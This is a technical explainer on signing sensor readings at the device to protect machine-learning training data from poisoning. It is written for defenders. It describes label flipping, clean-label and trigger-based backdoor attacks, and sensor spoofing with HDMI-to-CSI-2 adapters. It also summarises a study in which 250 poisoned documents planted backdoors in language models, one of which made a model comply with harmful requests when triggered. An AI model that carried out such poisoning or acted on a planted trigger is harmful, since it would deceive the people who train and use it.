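# Signing and verifying training data at the sensor to prevent data poisoning

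## Background: poisoned training data and signed sensor readings

Training-data poisoning means altering, adding or relabelling training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The data at risk often come from edge devices, which are sensors in the field, such as cameras, electricity meters and vibration sensors, together with their local processors. A reading from such a device crosses several computers and networks before it reaches a model, and an attacker who controls any one of them can change it. Signing data at the sensor defends against such changes. The device attaches a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and whoever builds the training set verifies the signature and discards data that fail the check.

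Suppose a factory has 200 vibration sensors on its fans, pumps and motors. Each sensor measures acceleration along three axes 100 times a second and stores each measurement as a two-byte number, so a reading takes 6 bytes. One sensor therefore produces 600 bytes a second, and all 200 produce 120,000, or about 10.4 gigabytes a day. Engineers pair these recordings with maintenance notes to train a model to detect faults. For instance, an unbalanced fan that turns 25 times a second shakes its housing at the same rate, and the model should learn to recognise that vibration.

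### Forms of poisoning

The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated detection rules for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Later attacks differ mainly in what the attacker changes.

Sometimes an attacker changes only the labels. Someone with access to the factory's maintenance notes marks recordings of unbalanced fans as healthy, and the model learns to ignore the shaking. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes the same kind of attack on wearable sensor systems, where attackers relabel the data used to train a model to recognise human activities. Because the readings don't change, conventional checks on input values have little to detect, a difficulty that *Online AutoML* (2026) stresses.

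Sources differ on how much data an attacker has to change. *Online AutoML* cites evidence that poisoning 2 to 5 percent of the training data can significantly damage a classifier, while NIST warns that label flipping may require changing a large share of the data to ruin a model's overall performance. Both can be right, because the amount depends on the model and the attacker's aim. In the factory, four to ten sensors produce 2 to 5 percent of the data.

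An attacker can also change the inputs. Malware on a gateway could shrink the 25-per-second vibration in every recording of a faulty fan, so that the model learns to associate faults with almost no vibration. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not the labels, and NIST considers it a realistic threat. NIST's report also describes an industrial case involving systems that detect attacks on plant equipment. These systems often retrain on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector treat such signals as normal, so it later misses the real attack.

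Hidden triggers, or backdoors, are more selective. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training examples and labels them as he chooses, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. BadNets, the first such attack, did this in 2017 with a small patch on images. In the factory, the pattern might be a brief burst of vibration added to recordings of faulty fans labeled "healthy". The model then works normally until the attacker reproduces the burst beside a failing machine. Triggers can also be physical objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings used in an attack on face recognition that NIST describes.

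Attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in its accuracy scores, but attacks on a few chosen cases do not, and NIST calls these targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The remedies it lists include proof of a dataset's integrity and records of its provenance, meaning where the data came from and what happened to them afterwards. For sensor data, that record has to begin near the sensor.

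### The path of one reading

Suppose a fan goes out of balance and shakes the sensor attached to its housing. A transducer turns the motion into a weak electrical signal. (In a typical accelerometer chip, a microscopic mass on springs lags behind the moving case, and a circuit measures the lag.) An amplifier strengthens the signal and a filter suppresses noise. An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) then samples the signal 100 times a second and writes each sample as a number. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes the transducer, amplifier, filter and ADC as the four main components of a modern sensor.

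From here on the reading is digital. A short wired link carries it to the device's processor. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists I2C and SPI as typical protocols for this link. The processor adds the time and the sensor's number, and packs one second of readings into a 600-byte block. It sends the block by radio to a gateway, a small computer that serves a group of sensors, and the gateway forwards it to a server, which may store it for months. Later, a technician opens the fan, finds the fault and writes it down, and an engineer uses that note to label the recordings from the preceding weeks. The label is therefore created long after the device has sent the readings. Finally, a script cuts the recordings into windows, shuffles them and feeds them to the training program.

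Different people can interfere at different stages. A visitor can reach the machine, a remote intruder may get into the processor or the gateway, and an employee with a storage password can rewrite last month's files. Many changes to the data are legitimate, however. The gateway may compress blocks and the script may resample them, and either step breaks a signature over the original bytes. In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu and colleagues give the example of cropping a photo before uploading it. The crop invalidates the photo's signature, and a checker cannot distinguish it from malicious tampering.

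### Hashes, keys and certificates

A **hash** is a short value that a fixed public procedure computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A matching hash proves that the data have not changed since the hash was computed, but only if the hash itself arrived safely. If an attacker replaces both a file and its published hash, the check will not detect the change. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) notes that training data rarely come with more than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an old function, and anyone can now produce two files with the same MD5 hash.

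A **Merkle tree** extends one hash to many items. Take an hour from one factory sensor, which is 3,600 one-second blocks. The device hashes each block, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left child ‖ right child)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". It repeats this until a single 32-byte value remains at the top. Changing any block changes the top value. To check one block, a verifier needs the block, the top value and at most 12 neighbouring hashes from the tree, or 384 bytes, instead of the hour's 2.16 million bytes. A successful check proves that the block belongs, unaltered and in that position, to the set to which the top value commits.

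Neither tool shows who produced the data. A device needs a key to do that. With a **message authentication code (MAC)**, the device and the verifier (the party that checks a device's signatures and proofs before accepting its data) share one secret key. The device computes a short tag from the key and the data, and the verifier repeats the computation and compares the two tags. A match proves that a holder of the key made the tag and that the data have not changed since. MACs take little energy to compute, which matters for a battery-powered device. But the verifier could have made the tag too, so a MAC cannot prove to a third party which of them made it, and a thief who copies the verifier's keys can forge data for all 200 sensors.

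A **digital signature** uses two keys, one private and one public. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the device hashes its data, signs the hash with its private key, and sends the signature with the data. The verifier hashes the data again and checks the signature with the device's public key, which cannot produce signatures and so need not be secret. A valid signature proves that the data are unchanged and that the holder of the private key signed them, and it can also convince third parties. NIST notes that these guarantees depend on keeping the private key secret.

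A public key is only a number, however, so the verifier needs to know which device it belongs to. A **certificate** is a statement, signed by a manufacturer or some other authority, that a given public key belongs to a given device. The factory can use the manufacturer's public key to check the certificates of all 200 sensors. But if the manufacturer's own signing key leaked, a forger could certify sensors that do not exist.

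### Hardware and software checks

A device controlled by malware will sign whatever the malware supplies, so the remaining concepts deal with the device itself. They start with the **root of trust**, the small part of a device, usually hardware, whose correct behaviour everyone assumes without proof. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a component that often supplies the device's identity and takes the first steps in assessing the other components. A common choice is a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate chip that keeps keys inside itself and signs on request.

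A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is an area of the processor that hardware isolates from the device's ordinary software. If the signing key and code are kept there, malware in the operating system cannot read the key or rewrite the code. However, a remote verifier cannot tell from the data alone whether a TEE produced it, and a flaw in the code inside the TEE undoes the protection.

When a sensor with **secure boot** powers up, code in read-only memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it. That program then checks the one after it, and the device refuses to run any program that fails. A successful start is evidence that the device loaded only approved software, but an intruder can still exploit a bug in that software while it runs.

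The factory's server does not observe any of this directly, but **remote attestation** lets it check a signed report from the device about its identity and software. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a device can assemble this report in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before starting it, usually by hashing it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's core in the same way. The verifier compares the signed measurements with the values it expects from approved software. It normally sends a fresh random number for the device to include, so that an intruder cannot replay an old, clean report. A valid report proves that a device with this key had loaded this software when it made the measurements, provided the root of trust worked correctly.

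### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows which key signed the data and that the data have not changed since, but not that the measurement is true. Someone in the factory could slip a rubber pad under sensor 117, or move the sensor from a failing fan to a healthy one. The key would be genuine, every hash would match, and attestation would confirm that the sensor was running approved software, but the training set would still gain a false record of the fan the sensor was supposed to monitor.

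Better cryptography does not close this gap, because a physical quantity such as a vibration or a voltage carries no key. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) place the limit of cryptographic protection at the analogue-to-digital converter (ADC). Modern cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital parts, they argue, but the step from a physical quantity to an analogue signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". They add that putting the sensing element, ADC and processor on a single chip does not help, because the sensing element stays exposed, and sound at the right pitch can disturb an accelerometer inside its package. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a cigarette lighter next to a temperature sensor produces a wrong reading that is authentic and correctly signed.

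A recent experiment shows the same gap in software. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, ran an offline question-answering assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and supplied its reference documents in signed packs. Checking only signatures and hashes let through six of nine attacks on the update process, and further checks on version, expiry, revocation and compatibility stopped those six. But when they signed a poisoned pack with a valid key, it passed all the pack checks. The assistant then answered none of 30 questions correctly, although it had previously answered all of them correctly, and 14 of its replies gave the planted answer. The assistant looked these documents up and did not train on them, so the figures are weak evidence about the effects on training. Signed training data has the same weakness,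 though, because the checks verify who signed the data, not whether it is true.

### From the trustworthy camera to training data

Signing at the sensor began with photographs. *The trustworthy digital camera* (Friedman, 1993) proposed a camera that signs its own pictures, because digital images have no negative to compare with a suspicious print. Friedman was an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his patent application of the same month, *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, already contains many of the field's later ideas. A secure microprocessor inside the camera holds a private key that nobody can read once the camera leaves the factory. The camera hashes each image, signs the hash and stores the signature next to the image file. Each camera has its own key, so cracking one does not discredit the rest, and Friedman suggests that the manufacturer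 destroy its copies of the keys. He extends the scheme to video and audio by signing a recording block by block.

Friedman also recognised that signing can't stop a photographer from lying with false perspective or a misleading caption, or from photographing a doctored print and presenting the result as an original. To help detect rephotographed prints, he had the camera record the focusing distance of the lens in the signed image, since a street scene taken from half a metre away is suspicious. Three years later, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (1996), in *An Authenticated Camera*, designed protocols to show which camera took an image, when and where, but the camera had to contact a base station before and after each series of images.

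Phones revived interest in the idea because they let strangers contribute measurements to shared databases. In 2009 Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, in *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*, quoted a transport researcher's worry that drivers might falsify their commuting data to keep others off an uncongested route. They built a small sensing unit whose TPM signed a hash of the readings, and argued that it would resist "data poisoning", by which they meant bogus contributions to the shared data. Their prototype attested the data but not yet the software, and they conceded that it did not protect against faked events or damaged sensors. In 2010 *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* offered two TPM-based designs, and Gilbert and colleagues sought to let phone owners blur a reading for privacy without losing the proof of its origin. By 2012 Liu and colleagues had used one key to sign both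 a location reading and the report on the software that produced it.

To defend machine learning models against poisoned data, Stokes and colleagues adapted a system for tracing news photos and video, and called the result VAMP. The dataset's creator makes a manifest, a signed file that lists data items, their hashes and their provenance. The hashes cover the labels as well as the data. The model's developer checks everything against the manifest before training starts. VAMP's protection begins when the manifest is made, so if somebody has already altered the vibration data at the gateway, the altered data will match the manifest and pass the check.

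## Deciding which poisoning attacks a signature at the device can stop

Signing at the sensor protects data from a much earlier point than VAMP's manifest does, but the device can sign only the reading, the time and the sensor's number, because the label, the resampled copy and the training program don't exist yet. An engineer deciding whether device signing is worthwhile should therefore first identify where an attacker could act.

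### Attack points along the path of a reading

A signature reveals changes to the data but can't prevent them, so it protects the model only if the team doesn't train on data that fails the check.

Suppose the processor in each factory sensor signs every one-second block of data, together with the time and the sensor's number, before sending it. A verifier checks the signatures just before training.

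| Where the attacker acts | Example in the factory | Effect of the device's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Someone clamps a weight to a healthy fan while the sensor records | Misses it: the device signs an accurate record of a staged event |
| Sensing element | Sound at the right pitch disturbs the accelerometer | Misses it: the false value exists before there are any bytes to sign |
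| Device software | Malware on the sensor halves the readings from failing fans | Misses it if the malware acts before signing or can use the key; reveals changes made after signing |
| Network | Malware on the gateway rewrites blocks, or sends blocks from invented sensors | Reveals it: neither kind of block passes the check |
| Storage | An employee edits last month's files | Reveals it, if the server has kept the original bytes and signatures |
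| Labelling | Someone marks recordings of unbalanced fans as healthy | Misses it: the label did not exist when the device signed |
| Training code | An intruder changes the script that resamples the recordings | Misses it: the script runs after the check |

The signature clearly stops the attack in only two rows, the network and storage. But one compromised gateway exposes every sensor behind it, and one storage password exposes months of data, so those two rows may include the easiest ways to change a large number of readings. Deletion is harder to judge because radio links also lose blocks. The signed times show a gap where a block is missing, but if an attacker drops only the recordings of failing fans, the gaps could look like bad reception.

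The last row of the table covers attackers who control the source code. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a separate capability from control of the training data. Such an attacker might alter the random number generator or a third-party library. The taxonomy describes one attack that manipulates the randomness used in training so that the model performs worse on chosen classes. This attack would work even if every reading carried a valid signature.

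The poisoned data in three real incidents would have passed a signature check. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-identical samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, which then misclassified that family of malware. In all three cases, the attackers used the ordinary channel for submitting data, and the operators kept updating their systems with what came through it. The equivalent for sensors is an attacker who owns a properly registered device.

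### Forty-eight changed labels

Labels are often the easiest thing to change, so the labelling row needs an example. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) attacked a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data were about 9,600 clips of single vehicles, recorded by fixed microphones at junctions in Melbourne. About 8,100 (84.4 percent) were of cars and about 260 (2.7 percent) were of trucks. The rest were of trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme converted each clip to a spectrogram, an image showing how the energy at each pitch changes over time, and trained a small image-recognition network on the spectrograms.

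The hypothetical attacker can write to some unsigned file in the pipeline, such as the spreadsheet of labels. Dahme picked 48 truck clips at random from the training data and changed their labels to "car" without altering the audio. Over three training runs, the poisoned models classified 95.7 percent of the test trucks as cars, while the clean model classified almost none of them as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6 percent with or without the attack.

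Dahme describes this as a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, and 48 is indeed 0.5 percent of 9,600. But the training set held only about 182 trucks:

48 ÷ 9,600 = 0.5 percent of all labels

48 ÷ 182 ≈ 26 percent of the truck training clips

So the attacker changed more than a quarter of the examples from which the model could learn what a truck sounds like, which makes the result less surprising. The changes are still no easier to catch by hand. The 48 clips are now labelled "car". If the same share of car clips as of truck clips went into the training set, about 5,700 training clips have that label, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is a recording of a truck.

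Why did overall accuracy not give the attack away? Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each class, weighted by the class's share of the test clips. If an attack damages only the truck class, then

lost accuracy = truck share × (truck accuracy before − truck accuracy after) ≤ truck share

Trucks are 2.7 percent of the clips, so failing on every truck lowers overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, which can be within the normal variation between training runs. The maximum drop is smaller for rarer classes: in a factory where 1 percent of recordings show a failing fan, a model could miss every failure and lose at most one point.

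Dahme's claim that this bound holds regardless of architecture or attack method is too strong. The bound holds only if the attack leaves the other classes unaffected, a condition that any particular attack may not meet. If the false labels also made the model mistake one more car in twenty for something else, accuracy would fall by a further 4.2 points, and somebody would probably notice.

The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the reported figures. If the clean model recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7 percent of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. Either the other classes improved by about as much, or the clean model was already misclassifying many trucks as something other than cars. The second explanation is plausible, since a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4 percent, only 3.2 points below the clean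 model. Dahme does not report how many trucks the clean model recognised.

The test set is also small. One of the published rates, 94.87 percent, equals 37 out of 39, which suggests about 39 test trucks, so a single clip moves the rate by 2.6 points. Dahme's 95 percent confidence interval for the main result runs from 88.4 to 100 percent. For the 2 percent poisoning rate, Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks, ten more than the training set seems to contain. The exact percentages therefore deserve caution. Dahme also acknowledges that the small truck class partly explains the attack's success and that other networks might behave differently. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on these figures, because a model that learns from wrong labels will tend to repeat them.

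In a second experiment, Dahme stamped a small white square on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks as a hidden trigger. The model then misclassified 94.87 percent of test trucks both with and without the square. The false labels alone had caused the errors, so an attacker who could change the labels did not need to alter the recordings.

If every microphone in Melbourne had signed its recordings, all 48 clips would have passed the check, because the sound was what the microphones had captured. The signatures would not have covered the labels, which somebody added later after listening to the clips or watching the junction.

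A table of accuracy for each class would expose the attack, unless the attacker had also changed the test labels. Dahme lists hashes of the spectrogram files as another way to catch the relabelling, but this must be a mistake, because relabelling doesn't change those files. A hash helps only if it covers the label, as it does in Dahme's own design, which hashes each clip's identifier, label and files together and commits the whole dataset to a signed Merkle tree.

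### Signing the data and the label together

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued for signing each piece of data together with its label. Many studies of poisoning assume that the attacker can change the label or the content of data that the victim has already collected. If the labelling process signs the two together, changing either one or moving a label to another recording invalidates the signature, and the attacker can't make a new one without the signing key.

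In the factory this takes two signatures. The sensor signs the recording at capture. Weeks later, when the technician finds the loose blade, the maintenance system signs the hash of the recording together with the label "unbalanced". The first signature ties the recording to a sensor, and the second ties the label to that recording and to whoever supplied it. If an intruder later edits the label spreadsheet, the second signature will fail verification, even though the first still passes.

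According to Raff and colleagues, an attacker can still alter the input before it reaches the labellers, which is clean-label poisoning and requires a stronger attack than changing labels. He can also corrupt the labelling, for instance by taking a job as a labeller, but he must then supply enough wrong labels to change the model without anyone noticing. Or he can combine the two. In each case he can affect only new data, so the defender can return to an older version of the dataset.

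This is a real improvement, but two parts of the argument are weaker for sensor data than they look. Returning to an older version works only if someone notices the attack and can tell when it began, and in Dahme's experiment the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal it. Raff and colleagues also suggest sending each item to several labellers, so that one dishonest worker has less influence. This suits traffic sounds, which any number of people can replay, but it suits fans less well, because the technician who repairs a fault may be the only person who ever sees it. When the class is rare, "enough wrong labels" can also be a small number, such as forty-eight, which would take a labeller a short week.

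How much of this protection a company needs depends on how likely an attack is. Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning near zero for the average company, since an attacker who can change large amounts of its data usually has easier ways to do harm. Their review of reported attacks found no poisoning by an outsider with little or partial knowledge of the system, but they excluded cases like Tay, in which people misled the system by hand. They favour signatures partly because training a model to resist attacks can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training and tends to make the model less accurate, while a signature does not change the model.

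### Text from the web

Some of the best-known poisoning results concern data that no sensor recorded. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

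The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

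Percentages can therefore make an attack look harder than it is, so anyone assessing a sensor dataset should also ask how many examples an attacker would need. But signing at the device would not stop this attack, because web pages don't come from a sensor. A signature from the website would show only that the website published the text, which the attacker may have arranged.

Official guidance is similarly pessimistic. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, notes that web-crawled data have no trusted original to hash. It suggests relying on agreement between sources instead, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

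Published lists of web links are a partial exception. An attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and replace the images there. According to the NSA guidance, an effective attack on one dataset can cost as little as $60. If the list's compiler recorded a hash of each image, the downloader can detect the swap and discard the file. As with VAMP's manifest, the hash only protects against changes made after it was created.

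### What guidance and law require

For data that an organisation collects itself, the NSA guidance is close to the two-signature arrangement in the factory. It recommends that the original data be signed and that whoever revises the data sign the revision. A cropped or resized image should be stored as a new database entry with a record of the change. Where possible, the database should be an append-only ledger, so that users can add entries but not rewrite old ones. Before each training run, the team should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the data.

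The guidance also recommends signature methods that would resist a quantum computer. Dahme argues that this matters for training data in particular because the records may have to support claims about a model for ten years or more, and an attacker who saves signed records today could forge new ones once such a computer exists.

However, the guidance does not specify who should sign the original. It advises organisations that use other people's datasets to sign them on arrival, which protects the data only from that point on. A factory that signed its readings when they reached the server would be following this advice but would still have no protection against tampering at the gateway. The guidance also quotes a warning that provenance records alone do not let anyone determine whether content is "true".

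The guidance's advice on telling an attack from normal data drift could mislead. It suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a patient attacker who has read it can poison the data slowly, and he has plenty of time to do so if the detector retrains on plant data.

In NIST's voluntary taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues put protecting the data's provenance and integrity after removing suspicious examples. This order makes sense because sealing an already poisoned dataset preserves the poison. Signing at the sensor adds an earlier layer of protection, so whoever cleans the data can at least be sure which device produced each reading.

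The European Union has a binding rule on data poisoning. Article 15 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against threats that include "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". The measures must cover prevention, detection and response, but only "where appropriate", and the article does not mention signatures or any other method. A provider could try to comply with signed readings, statistical checks on the data, or both.

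This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers were to follow were late. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the new timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU law already regulates. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so providers have little guidance on what counts as an adequate defence against poisoning.

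The rule may not cover the factory's fault detector. The amending regulation narrows the term "safety component", one of the tests for high-risk systems, to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It excludes systems that serve only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. A detector that helps the maintenance team plan its week would probably fall outside the definition. The same detector would be much more likely to count as a safety component if the manufacturer sold it to shut down a fan before a blade breaks loose, and Article 15 could then apply to the data that trained it.

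## Choosing the point in the device where data are signed

A signature protects a reading only from changes made after signing. Any hardware or software that handles the reading earlier could change it and the signature would still verify, so the engineer has to trust all of those components. Signing closer to the measurement reduces the number of components to trust, but it usually requires new hardware and leaves less opportunity to compress or clean the data before signing.

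### Five places to sign

| Where the signature is made | What the engineer must trust | What an attacker can alter before signing | Hardware needed | Upgrading existing devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The gateway, the radio link and every sensor behind it | Readings inside the sensors or on the radio link | Nothing new on the sensors | Easy: update the gateways |
| Application software on the device | The application, the operating system and any program with administrator rights | Readings anywhere in the device's software or wiring | None | Easy: update the software |
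| TEE on the main processor | The processor and the code inside the TEE | Readings on the wire from the sensor | A processor with a TEE that can control the sensor | Possible on some devices |
| The sensor's own microcontroller | The microcontroller and its firmware | Signals between the sensing element and the microcontroller | A sensor module with a programmable controller and a protected key | Rare: usually means a new sensor |
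| Sensor chip | The chip's design and its manufacturer | The physical quantity and the analogue signal | A new chip | Impossible without replacing the sensor |

Signing at the gateway is the cheapest option. If ten gateways each serve 20 of the factory's sensors, the company has to update only ten computers and manage ten keys. The signatures protect the data on the server and during months of storage. But a gateway signs whatever arrives by radio, and an intruder who takes over one gateway can forge the readings of 20 sensors. That is 10 percent of the data, and forging 2 to 5 percent may be enough to damage a classifier.

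Signing in ordinary software on each sensor also protects the radio link and the gateway. However, Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that such software can show only that it received certain bytes, not that they came from the sensor. Keys are also easier to steal from ordinary software. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted the signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and so defeated both companies' image authentication systems.

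A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the signing key away from malware, but if the operating system still reads the sensor and passes the readings to the TEE, malware can change them before the TEE signs them. The TEE has to read the sensor itself, so anyone planning to upgrade existing devices should check whether the processor can give the TEE sole control of the sensor's connection.

These distinctions are less clear in small devices. One of the factory's vibration sensors may contain a single microcontroller that reads the accelerometer, runs the application and operates the radio. Security then depends mainly on whether the code that reads and signs the data is isolated from the radio code, through which a remote intruder will probably enter.

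### Two designs from 2010

Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman of Microsoft compared two ways of building a phone whose readings an outside service could trust. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* presents a choice between stronger security and cheaper hardware. *Trusted sensors*, their patent on both designs, explains how each would work (Saroiu and Wolman, 2014).

The cheaper design needs only a TPM. It relies on a **hypervisor**, software that divides the phone into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. The user's operating system and apps run in guest machines. Only a root machine, which the user can't enter, has access to the sensors. When an app requests a reading from the hypervisor, the root machine reads the sensor and the clock, and the TPM signs both values. The app can forward the signed result but can't alter it undetected. A service can then match a photo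 with a location if the same TPM signed both and the two times are, for example, less than five seconds apart.

This design's security depends on the phone's software. Secure boot checks that the phone starts with the right hypervisor, but a bug in the hypervisor or the root machine could still let malware supply false readings for the TPM to sign. The design also doesn't protect the wiring, so someone who disconnects the sensor and attaches a signal generator will get valid signatures.

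In the more secure design, each sensor has TPM-like functions and signs its own readings, so malware on the phone can't forge them. Every sensor then needs a processor powerful enough to sign, and Saroiu and Wolman note that a faster processor costs more and uses more energy.

They economised on the clock. Because a secure clock in every sensor would be hard to build, the sensors share a counter in the phone's TPM. Before signing, a sensor increments the counter, obtains the new value with the TPM's signature, and signs that value together with the reading. The counter gives the order of readings but not their times, so the phone takes each important reading between two GPS readings, which do include the time:

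GPS reading at time t₁, counter 41

vibration reading, counter 42

GPS reading at time t₃, counter 43

The service checks that the counters are in order, that one TPM signed them all, that the sensors belong to the same phone, and that t₃ − t₁ is less than about a minute. These checks show, to within a minute, when the phone measured the vibration. That is precise enough to match a recording with a repair made weeks later, but not with the position of a shaft that turns 25 times a second. GPS also works poorly inside a factory. The service records which sensors belong to which phone during an initial registration, which is reliable only if the phone is free of malware at the time.

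For training data, having only an approximate time is usually a smaller drawback than depending on a hypervisor. The greater obstacle was that nobody sold sensors that signed their own data, and Saroiu and Wolman did not build one.

### Settings and processing

In 2012 Liu and colleagues, including Saroiu and Wolman, called signed raw readings "too rudimentary" for many applications. Besides the problem of cropped photos, they pointed out that an authentic reading can still mislead if the verifier does not know the sensor's settings. Some GPS receivers, for example, have a simulation mode that reports made-up locations. Liu and colleagues therefore made the signature cover the settings too, which for a camera would include the flash, exposure and white balance.

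The factory's accelerometers could have the same problem. Many accelerometers let the processor choose a measuring range, such as ±2 g or ±16 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With two-byte numbers, a shake of 0.5 g reads as 8,192 on the narrow range and 1,024 on the wide one. Malware that secretly switched a sensor to the wide range would make a failing fan appear to shake one-eighth as hard, without altering any data. Signing the data inside the sensor would not help unless the sensor also signed its range.

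Liu and colleagues allowed signed readings to be processed by protecting the code that processes them. This code checks the signature on the raw reading, changes the reading and uploads the result, while the system prevents malware from altering the code as it runs. Proving to a distant verifier that the right code ran is a separate problem. The researchers built one version on an x86 processor with a hypervisor and a simpler one on ARM's TrustZone, a widely used TEE. Both versions produced trusted readings only for GPS, and only the x86 version supported protected processing.

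The factory can avoid most of this complexity. Its 200 sensors produce a total of 120,000 bytes a second, so the devices can sign and send the raw readings, and the server can process them after checking the signatures. Raw video is harder to send because, even at a low resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, with two bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, it takes up 18.4 million bytes a second. A camera will often have to compress its video before sending it, so the engineer must either put the compression before the signature or trust the code that compresses the video after signing.

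### The wire between sensor and processor

Even a perfect TEE can be given fake data over the wire that connects it to the sensor. Most cameras in phones and cars send their data over CSI-2, which in its standard form has neither encryption nor authentication. Jang describes how to exploit this with commercially available adapters that convert HDMI, the signal computers send to monitors, into CSI-2. The attacker connects the adapter in place of the camera and plays a fake video on a laptop. The processor accepts the video as live, and the device signs it with its genuine key. The factory's accelerometers are vulnerable in the same way, because they send their data over I2C or SPI, neither of which has built-in authentication.

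Whether the wire needs protection depends on who the attacker is. A remote intruder can't attach an adapter, so a TEE may be enough. Someone with access to the factory floor can attach one, but has to open each device by hand. That limits the scale of the attack, though not by much if tampering with four to ten sensors is enough for it to succeed. The case for protecting the wire is strongest when the device's owner gains from false data, as with the drivers who might falsify their commuting records, because the owner can tamper with the device undisturbed.

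The MIPI Alliance maintains CSI-2, and its *MIPI Camera Security Framework* protects image data sent from the sensor to the processor. The two chips first authenticate each other and establish a secure session. An HDMI adapter connected in place of the sensor fails authentication if it has no accepted key. The sensor then adds a message authentication code (MAC) to the image data, and the processor recomputes it and can reject data that do not match. Because the protection runs from one chip to the other, a bridge or other component between them can forward the data but can't change them undetected.

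Manufacturers can choose how much to protect. Sensors with limited hardware can use integrity protection alone, while more capable ones can also encrypt. The MAC can cover each message, each type of data or each frame. The framework also allows protection for only part of a frame, or none at all, so an engineer who buys a compliant camera still needs to check how the manufacturer configured it.

MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* reports the December 2025 release of the last of the original four specifications, which protects commands sent to the sensor. These commands include changes of settings, so the specification addresses the camera equivalent of switching an accelerometer's range. The alliance also planned updates for 2026 that would halve the number of handshake steps before secure video can start. Only its members can obtain the security specifications, which makes them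 hard for outsiders to review. The alliance designed them for cars but says they also suit other machine-vision systems.

Authenticating the link between the sensor and the processor does not replace a signature, because the two share the MAC key and the MAC therefore proves nothing to an outside verifier. Jang notes that the framework's protection ends at the processor, and proposes extending it by passing the authenticated frames directly into a TEE, which would convert them to their final format and sign them before ordinary software can access them. This would stop the adapter attack, but all the conversion code would have to run inside the TEE, where any bug could undermine the signature. Jang also overstates the result by calling it a "photon to file" chain, since the chain starts at the sensor's digital output and a camera pointed at a screen would still sign the resulting image.

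### Signing in the sensor's microcontroller

The alternative is to sign the data inside the sensor module. *Trusted Sensors for Participatory Sensing and IoT Applications* (Haider, Höberl and Rinner, 2016) notes that a typical module already has a small controller, usually a microcontroller, and proposes that the controller's firmware sign each reading before the main processor receives it. Secure boot would check the firmware at every start. The sensor would derive its key from tiny manufacturing differences in its own chip, so it would not need a separate TPM.

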